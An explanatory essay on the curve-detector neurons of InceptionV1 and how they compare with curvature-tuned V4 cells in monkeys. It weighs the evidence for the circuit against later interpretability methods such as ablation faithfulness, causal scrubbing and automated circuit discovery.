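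A unit can fit well without being a curve detector. The fits improved slightly with depth up to the last layer, where each unit stands for a category such as a breed of dog. In these last layers, the range of responses to the shapes was only a third to a half as wide as the range for photographs. A category unit can therefore appear tuned to curvature when tested only with silhouettes, just as 4a:406 looked like a curve detector until the group saw its photographs of cups and pans. When Pospisil's team looked at photographs, the ones that most excited some of the V4-like units, particularly in the middle layers, were consistent with a preference for object boundaries.

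Researchers have also made the comparison in reverse, by measuring AlexNet's responses to images that monkeys' neurons prefer. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, they obtained these images, called prototypes, for sites in several visual areas. They selected 249 AlexNet units that responded more to curved patterns of stripes than to straight ones. For one of the monkeys, these units' average response, in standard deviations, was 0.10 to images from V4, −0.12 to those from V1 and V2, and 0.02 to those from IT. Each average has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between V4 and the earlier areas is clear, but the difference between V4 and IT is small. The result is still useful evidence because nobody drew the prototypes to contain curves.

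### Building a curvature cell from oriented cells

Researchers rely on models to explain how a monkey's cells might be wired to respond to curves. *Curvature sensitive cells in the modular structure of the visual cortex* (Citti and Liontou, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which curvature cells take their input from orientation cells, not directly from the image.

Each orientation cell has a position $(x, y)$ and a preferred direction $\theta$, so a contour in the image corresponds to a path through a space with three dimensions. If a prime denotes the change per unit of length along the contour, the path satisfies

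$$x' = \cos\theta, \qquad y' = \sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature. Along a straight line, $\theta$ stays the same. Along an arc with a radius of 60 pixels, it changes by about 0.95 degrees per pixel, or 7.6 degrees between neighbouring positions in 3a. A cell that adds up orientation cells along such a path responds to an arc of that curvature. This is the tangent rule that the OpenAI group found in InceptionV1's weights, in a different notation.

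Citti and Liontou model V1 and present no new recordings, so the agreement is between a theory and a network. Their model includes rescaled as well as rotated copies of each curvature cell, while the ten neurons in 3b are only rotated copies, and each tolerates a range of radii.

Other models produce similar responses through different mechanisms. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* compares a model that has an intermediate curvature stage with one that goes straight from oriented cells to shape cells. Their median correlations with V4 cells were 0.71 and 0.72 on the data used to fit them, and 0.60 and 0.57 on other data. The paper's stronger argument for the curvature stage is that V4 cells are sensitive to a shape's position within the receptive field, a sensitivity the direct model does not reproduce. Another proposal derives curvature from end-stopped cells, which respond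 less to a line once it extends past a certain length. Responses to shapes alone do not distinguish these mechanisms, so a match between V4 and InceptionV1 on drawn curves is weak evidence that they share a circuit.

### A natural step, or the same test twice?

Any system that learns from images may naturally develop curve detectors. The outlines of objects mostly change direction gradually, so neighbouring edges tend to lie along smooth curves, and a layer that combines edges can use this regularity. In support of this explanation, curve detectors or curve features appear in several convolutional designs, in networks trained on scenes, and in transformers trained with labels, captions or images alone. AlexNet's strongest curvature tuning also disappeared when its weights were random.

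But the studies are not independent. The OpenAI group copied its drawn stimuli from V4 research, and Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves and families of neurons. The transformer researchers copied the group's radial plot, and looked for curve detectors because earlier articles had described them. Pasupathy and Connor designed their shapes partly around curvature tuning that they had already found. Researchers who search with drawings of curves are likely to find units that respond to curves, and may not notice that the same units respond to something else.

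Researchers' shared expectations cannot explain all of the evidence. People chose which neurons to study and what to call them, but nobody told the program that optimised the images to draw a curve. The untrained network received the same shapes as the trained one and gave weaker results. Curve tuning therefore seems likely to be a real and common result of learning from photographs. The claim that networks and monkeys have the same curve detectors is less secure, because the V4 cells distinguish how sharp a curve is and which side of a contour the object is on, and the tests used on both mostly measure what they have in common.

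Olah and colleagues suggested finding a feature in an artificial network that biologists have not seen, and then looking for it in the brain. Shared expectations could not easily explain a match. Some neuroscientists told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Curve detectors cannot be used for this test because biologists already knew of them.

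## How strong the proof is by later standards

The most favorable outside review of the curve study came in 2021, in a review of the Circuits thread for an AI alignment newsletter. Three distinct kinds of evidence were usually enough to convince the reviewer, who admired the articles for supplying three more. The reviewer was particularly persuaded by the hand-written copy. Rebuilding a circuit of about 50,000 parameters from scratch seemed to them a good validation of the method, though still far from the billions of parameters in a large language model.

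Several kinds of evidence support a claim more strongly than one kind does only if they are at least partly independent. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments: optimised images, photographs, drawn curves, rotated photographs, the weights into the neurons, the later neurons that use them, and the hand-written copy. If each argument is three times as likely to turn out well when the neurons detect curves as when they don't, seven independent arguments would multiply the odds that they do by 3⁷, or 2,187. But reading the weights relies on labels for the 3a neurons, which come largely from optimised images and photographs, and the copy relies on the reading of the weights. If the seven arguments amount to three independent ones, the odds rise only 27-fold, which is still strong support for the main claim. The arguments do little to show that the neurons detect only curves, because nearly all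 seven would turn out just as well if 3b:379 had a rare second function.

Rabiza counts the study as a successful decomposition, but some philosophers of science in the same tradition are stricter and expect an explanation of a mechanism to detail every causally relevant part. Rabiza concedes that explanations of neural networks fall short of this, because they describe a computation and omit the hardware, and treats them as "mechanism sketches" that leave out some structural details on purpose. That is a fair reason to ignore the chips that run InceptionV1, but not the many unexplained small weights into the curve neurons, which are part of the computation.

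Rabiza also responds to the philosopher Creel, who doubts that a map of components helps when they are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza proposes mapping larger units, such as circuits. The curve study supports this, since one rule covers ten neurons and most of the weights that matter to them. But Rabiza grants that such maps may not reveal the high-level rules that govern a whole system. For example, knowing how 3b:379 detects an arc doesn't tell us how InceptionV1 decides between a husky and an Eskimo dog.

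Olah and colleagues knew of proposals to judge interpretability research by benchmarks or user studies, but preferred to treat it as a natural science, in which researchers make small claims that an experiment could prove false. They thought their seven arguments met the standards of evidence used in neuroscience. Much of the field has since turned to benchmarks. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, criticises the ad hoc evaluations used to compare methods, and treats the ability to locate a mechanism precisely and validate it causally as the main goal. The curve study is weakest on causal validation, because none of its seven arguments involves removing or altering anything inside InceptionV1.

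### Keeping or removing the circuit

Most later tests rely on ablation, in which a researcher overwrites some of a network's activations with zeros, averages or values from another input. A circuit is faithful if the network behaves normally when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is complete if ablating the circuit itself destroys the behaviour, and minimal if every part of it makes a difference. The usual faithfulness score for a circuit $C$ in a network $G$ is

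$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour and $\varnothing$ means that everything is ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole network.

In most of this research, $m$ depends on the network's final output, but the curve circuit ends in the middle of InceptionV1. This mismatch arose because the meaning of "circuit" changed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) explains that researchers now use the word broadly for a collection of network components and some of their connections, often those that perform one task. For a curve neuron, a sensible $m$ is the correlation between its pre-activations in the intact and ablated networks over a large sample of photographs. $F(C)$ then equals that correlation.

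| Test | What to do with 3b:379 | What would count against the group's account |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Keep its inputs from lines and early curves in 3a and ablate the rest | It responds normally to drawn arcs, but its responses to photographs change a lot |
| Completeness | Ablate the lines and early curves and keep the rest | It still prefers curves at its usual orientation |
| Minimality | Ablate one group of inputs at a time, such as the opposed curves | Its responses stay the same, so that group has no role |

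Researchers could run all three tests today. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software library that combines thirteen algorithms for finding circuits with six diagnostics and matched baselines. The baselines matter because a high score for the lines and early curves would not support the explanation if a random set of 3a neurons of the same size preserved the responses of 3b:379 nearly as well.

The choice of ablation can also determine the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores for circuits in language models are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network. The same problem would affect a curve neuron. In the invented example below, the neuron has a bias of −100, and its unexplained inputs add −60 on average.

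| Crop | Lines and early curves | Other inputs | Original pre-activation | Other inputs set to 0 | Other inputs set to −60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear curve | 300 | −70 | 130 | 200 | 140 |
| Flat arc | 140 | −50 | −10 | 40 | −20 |
| Plain background | 20 | −60 | −140 | −80 | −140 |

If the unexplained inputs are set to zero, the neuron fires on the flat arc, and a researcher might conclude that those inputs are needed to reject flat arcs. If they are set to their averages instead, the neuron doesn't fire, and they appear only to shift the threshold. Both tests are legitimate, but setting the inputs to zero is stricter. It tests whether the lines and early curves explain the neuron's entire output, while using averages tests whether they explain how its output varies from one photograph to another.

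*Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska, 2026), a study of vision transformers, uses a more natural replacement. It cuts the object out of a photograph, fills the hole with plausible background, and runs the network on the altered image. It then restores the original activations only along the connections in the proposed circuit. The same test could be run on 3b:379 by painting out an arc and restoring only what the line and early curve neurons send to it. If most of the response came back, those connections would be enough to produce most of it in a real photograph, where texture and other edges surround the curve.

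Žukowska criticises earlier circuit research in vision for listing important neurons without modelling the connections between them. That criticism does not apply to the curve study, which gives the sign of each main connection and its position along the arc, more detail than many later circuit studies give.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Faithfulness and completeness depend only on the output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out that they don't ensure that a circuit reflects the network's internal computation. A researcher could keep the right inputs to 3b:379, score well, and still be wrong about what the neuron does with them.

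Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test an explanation of how a network works. The researcher states which properties of the input each part of the network depends on. A program then replaces each part's activation with its activation on a different input that has the same properties. If the explanation is correct, these replacements should not change the network's behaviour. The more the behaviour changes, the worse the explanation. Redwood Research tried this on a small language model that continues repeated sequences and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

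For 3b:379, the explanation would be that the neuron depends only on the direction and strength of the contour in each cell of its 5×5 grid. Given a photograph of a cup's rim, a program would replace the line and early-curve activations in each cell with those from another photograph in which a contour of similar strength runs in the same direction. It would replace the activations of the other 3a neurons with those from randomly chosen photographs. If the neuron's activation was 400 on the cup and stayed between 350 and 450 after most of these swaps, the explanation would pass on that photograph. If the activation ranged from 0 to 600, the neuron would depend on something the explanation omits.

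The tangent rule leaves out combing, so a curve detector's response to a bicycle wheel should drop when random activations replace those of the neurons that detect the spokes. The size of the drop would measure how incomplete the rule is on real photographs.

Causal scrubbing is too lenient towards vague explanations. Suppose someone claims that 3b:379 depends on everything in its receptive field. The test then has nothing to replace, so the activation stays exactly the same and the claim passes without explaining the neuron. The test also can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions for every input. It works best with a penalty for claiming that too many things are relevant.

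Causal abstraction requires a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Changing a variable in the simple model should have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, an unsigned reference page from Mechanistic Validity, describes such models as the formal language that gives meaning to causal scrubbing and to patching, which copies activations from one input into the network's processing of another.

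The toy curve unit with three line units and a bias of −2 could serve as the simple model. Suppose a researcher shows it the matching arch but takes the left line unit's value from a picture of a bowl. The left unit then contributes −0.5 instead of 1, the sum falls from 3 to 1.5, and the curve unit stops firing. The corresponding experiment in InceptionV1 would show the network an arch and overwrite the activations of the line and early curve neurons on the left side of the grid with their activations for a bowl. According to the tangent rule, 3b:379 should respond much less, even though the total amount of curved contour is the same. If the response hardly changed, the neuron would be detecting curved contours in any arrangement, and the account of how the weights build an arc would be wrong.

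These tests also have critics. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a song that mocks interpretability methods, singles out causal interventions and sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders. It also links the field's constant worry about methods to its still-unsettled goals.

### Automated searches

Researchers who automated the search for circuits began mostly with language models. A well-known algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from a model's output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Its designers checked that it recovered a circuit that people had already found by hand. Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes judging algorithms against hand-found "ground truth" circuits as more important than the algorithm itself. The curve circuit could be used in the same way, because people know its main connections in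 detail. If an algorithm found more than they did, it would be hard to tell whether the extra parts were the algorithm's mistakes or parts that people had missed.

This has already happened with another circuit in InceptionV1. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, scored the connection between neuron $m$ in one layer and neuron $n$ in the next by

$$s(m,n) = \operatorname*{mean}_x\; |a_m(x)|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x)\rVert_2}{\partial a_m},$$

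averaged over images $x$ of one kind. The score is high if $m$ is active on these images and a small increase in $m$ would raise $n$. Using 100 photographs of cars, they recovered the car detector in 4c and the three neurons in 4b that Olah and colleagues had connected to it, along with additional neurons that respond to cars.

They also compared this score with the older practice of choosing neurons by weight size. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and then cut the supposed circuit for one object in the network's last three layers. Cutting the circuits chosen by weight size barely affected accuracy, as if the neurons had been picked at random. Cutting those chosen by the new score had a large and specific effect. Without the sports-car circuit, when shown a sports car and a loafer, the network was about equally likely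 to choose any class that included a loafer.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* also reports a weakness in using weight size to judge which filters matter to a neuron. The researchers took 60 random neurons from each of several networks, including InceptionV1, and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the filters leading to each one. Judging by the correlation between each neuron's original and pruned responses to 2,000 photographs, choosing filters by their estimated effect on the neuron preserved its responses better than choosing those with the largest weights.

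The difference arises because a neuron's contribution depends on its activation as well as its weight. A 3a neuron with a weight of 0.4 and a typical activation of 5 adds 2 to a curve neuron's pre-activation, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 100 adds 10. Ranking by weight puts the first neuron ahead even though it contributes less. The group's attribution method avoids this mistake by multiplying weights by activations, but the published lists of strongest connections rank by weight. The curve circuit is less vulnerable to this mistake than the circuits that Rajaram and colleagues tested, because it is close to the input pixels and its large weights form a clear spatial pattern that a poor ranking would not produce. The weights that the group did not list have no such pattern to guard against the mistake.

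Rajaram and colleagues did not test curves, and their method would probably give an incomplete account of 3b:379. It gives each pair of neurons a single score, so the result would not show that lines have to lie along the arc. Inhibitory inputs get negative scores, so an algorithm that keeps only the highest scores would leave out the opposed curves. An automated search could still find excitatory inputs that the original researchers overlooked.

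In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon (2025) built separate circuits for the concepts in a chosen image in another classifier, ResNet50, but still considers it hard to locate where a network encodes a visual concept. Automated circuits can also be fragile. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares circuits that an algorithm checked only on sampled images with circuits that have a mathematical guarantee for every image within a small distance of the originals. In one example from a network that reads traffic signs, a sampled circuit of 35 channels shifted its focus when the researchers altered the sign slightly. A guaranteed circuit of 26 channels did not, and it matched the full network more closely. The examples were chosen to show this contrast, so we can't infer from them how common it is. The same check would be useful for curve neurons, because tiny changes to an arc can change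 their response by several standard deviations. A simplified circuit that responded smoothly to those changes would be easier to understand but would describe InceptionV1 less accurately.

### Was the case too easy?

The group chose curves partly for convenience, so a sceptic could accept all its claims about 3b:379 and still expect the same methods to fail on most other neurons.

Olah and colleagues reply that none of their seven arguments is specific to curves. They used the same methods, with some adjustments, on high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had predicted. The 2021 reviewer valued that study mainly for this reason. Olah and colleagues also place curve detectors between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many people doubt. On this view, curves were a fair test because people disagreed about them.

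The reply shows that the methods transfer, but not how often they succeed. Both families are in the early layers, where the group understood most neurons. In later layers, polysemantic neurons limited the original circuit research, according to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), which used learned features instead. That study removed one feature's activity, looked for the largest change in the next layer, and found circuits that link the 5×5 branches of successive layers.

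Random sampling is the best protection against selection bias, and the 60 random neurons per network are a start. Some of them kept nearly the same responses with very few filters, while others degraded quickly as the researchers removed more. In AlexNet, 13 filters were enough to approximate one neuron that had 12,864 filters leading to it. A circuit that small fits in one diagram, but someone still has to work out what the 13 filters compute. The uneven results suggest that curve neurons may be unusually simple, and pruning them in the same way would show how they compare with the random neurons.

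The strength of this objection depends on the claim. The curve neurons are evidence against the view that no neuron beyond the first layer is meaningful, no matter how the group chose them. But ten neurons chosen for convenience are very weak evidence that most of InceptionV1 consists of understandable circuits.

### Months for ten neurons

The other objection is the time required. If InceptionV1's neurons formed 1,000 families of ten and each family took three months, analyzing the whole network would take 250 years. Large language models have far more parameters. In his talk, Olah called understanding the neurons and then the weights "two not at all easy steps".

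The group replied that a researcher can usually see a neuron family's main function at a glance. They considered a neuron's optimised images and top photographs together to be strong evidence of what it does, and anyone could look these up in seconds on a website that OpenAI ran. They said they had understood the basics of the curve neurons the first time they saw them. The months of work mainly confirmed that impression and added detail.

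Neuron 4a:406, the cup-and-pan neuron that looked like a curve detector on drawn arcs, only partly supports this reply. A quick look that included photographs would have given the right answer. But some combinations of evidence lead researchers to a confident wrong label, and a researcher who already expects curves may stop looking too early. Olah and colleagues also wrote that many neurons are mysterious at first and don't match anyone's guesses, so for those neurons there is no correct first impression to confirm.

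A quick look at the photographs that activate a neuron most also can't establish the stronger claims, because those photographs show little about weak activations, gaps between orientations or the streaks in the heatmaps. The long study was needed to examine these, and some of them turned out to limit the original claims.

For the main function, the reply depends on how often first impressions are right, which the curve study can't establish. Its ten neurons are rotated copies of one another, so they count as one confirmed impression. Even if first impressions were wrong for 30% of families, a long study of one family would confirm the impression 70% of the time, and studies of two families would both do so 49% of the time.

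Researchers could measure the error rate of quick labels by labelling 50 random neurons after a brief look, then studying each one at length with photographs from its whole activation range and ablations of its inputs. If the long studies changed five labels, the error rate would probably be between 4% and 21%. Someone who built a circuit from 20 quickly labelled neurons should then expect one to four wrong labels.
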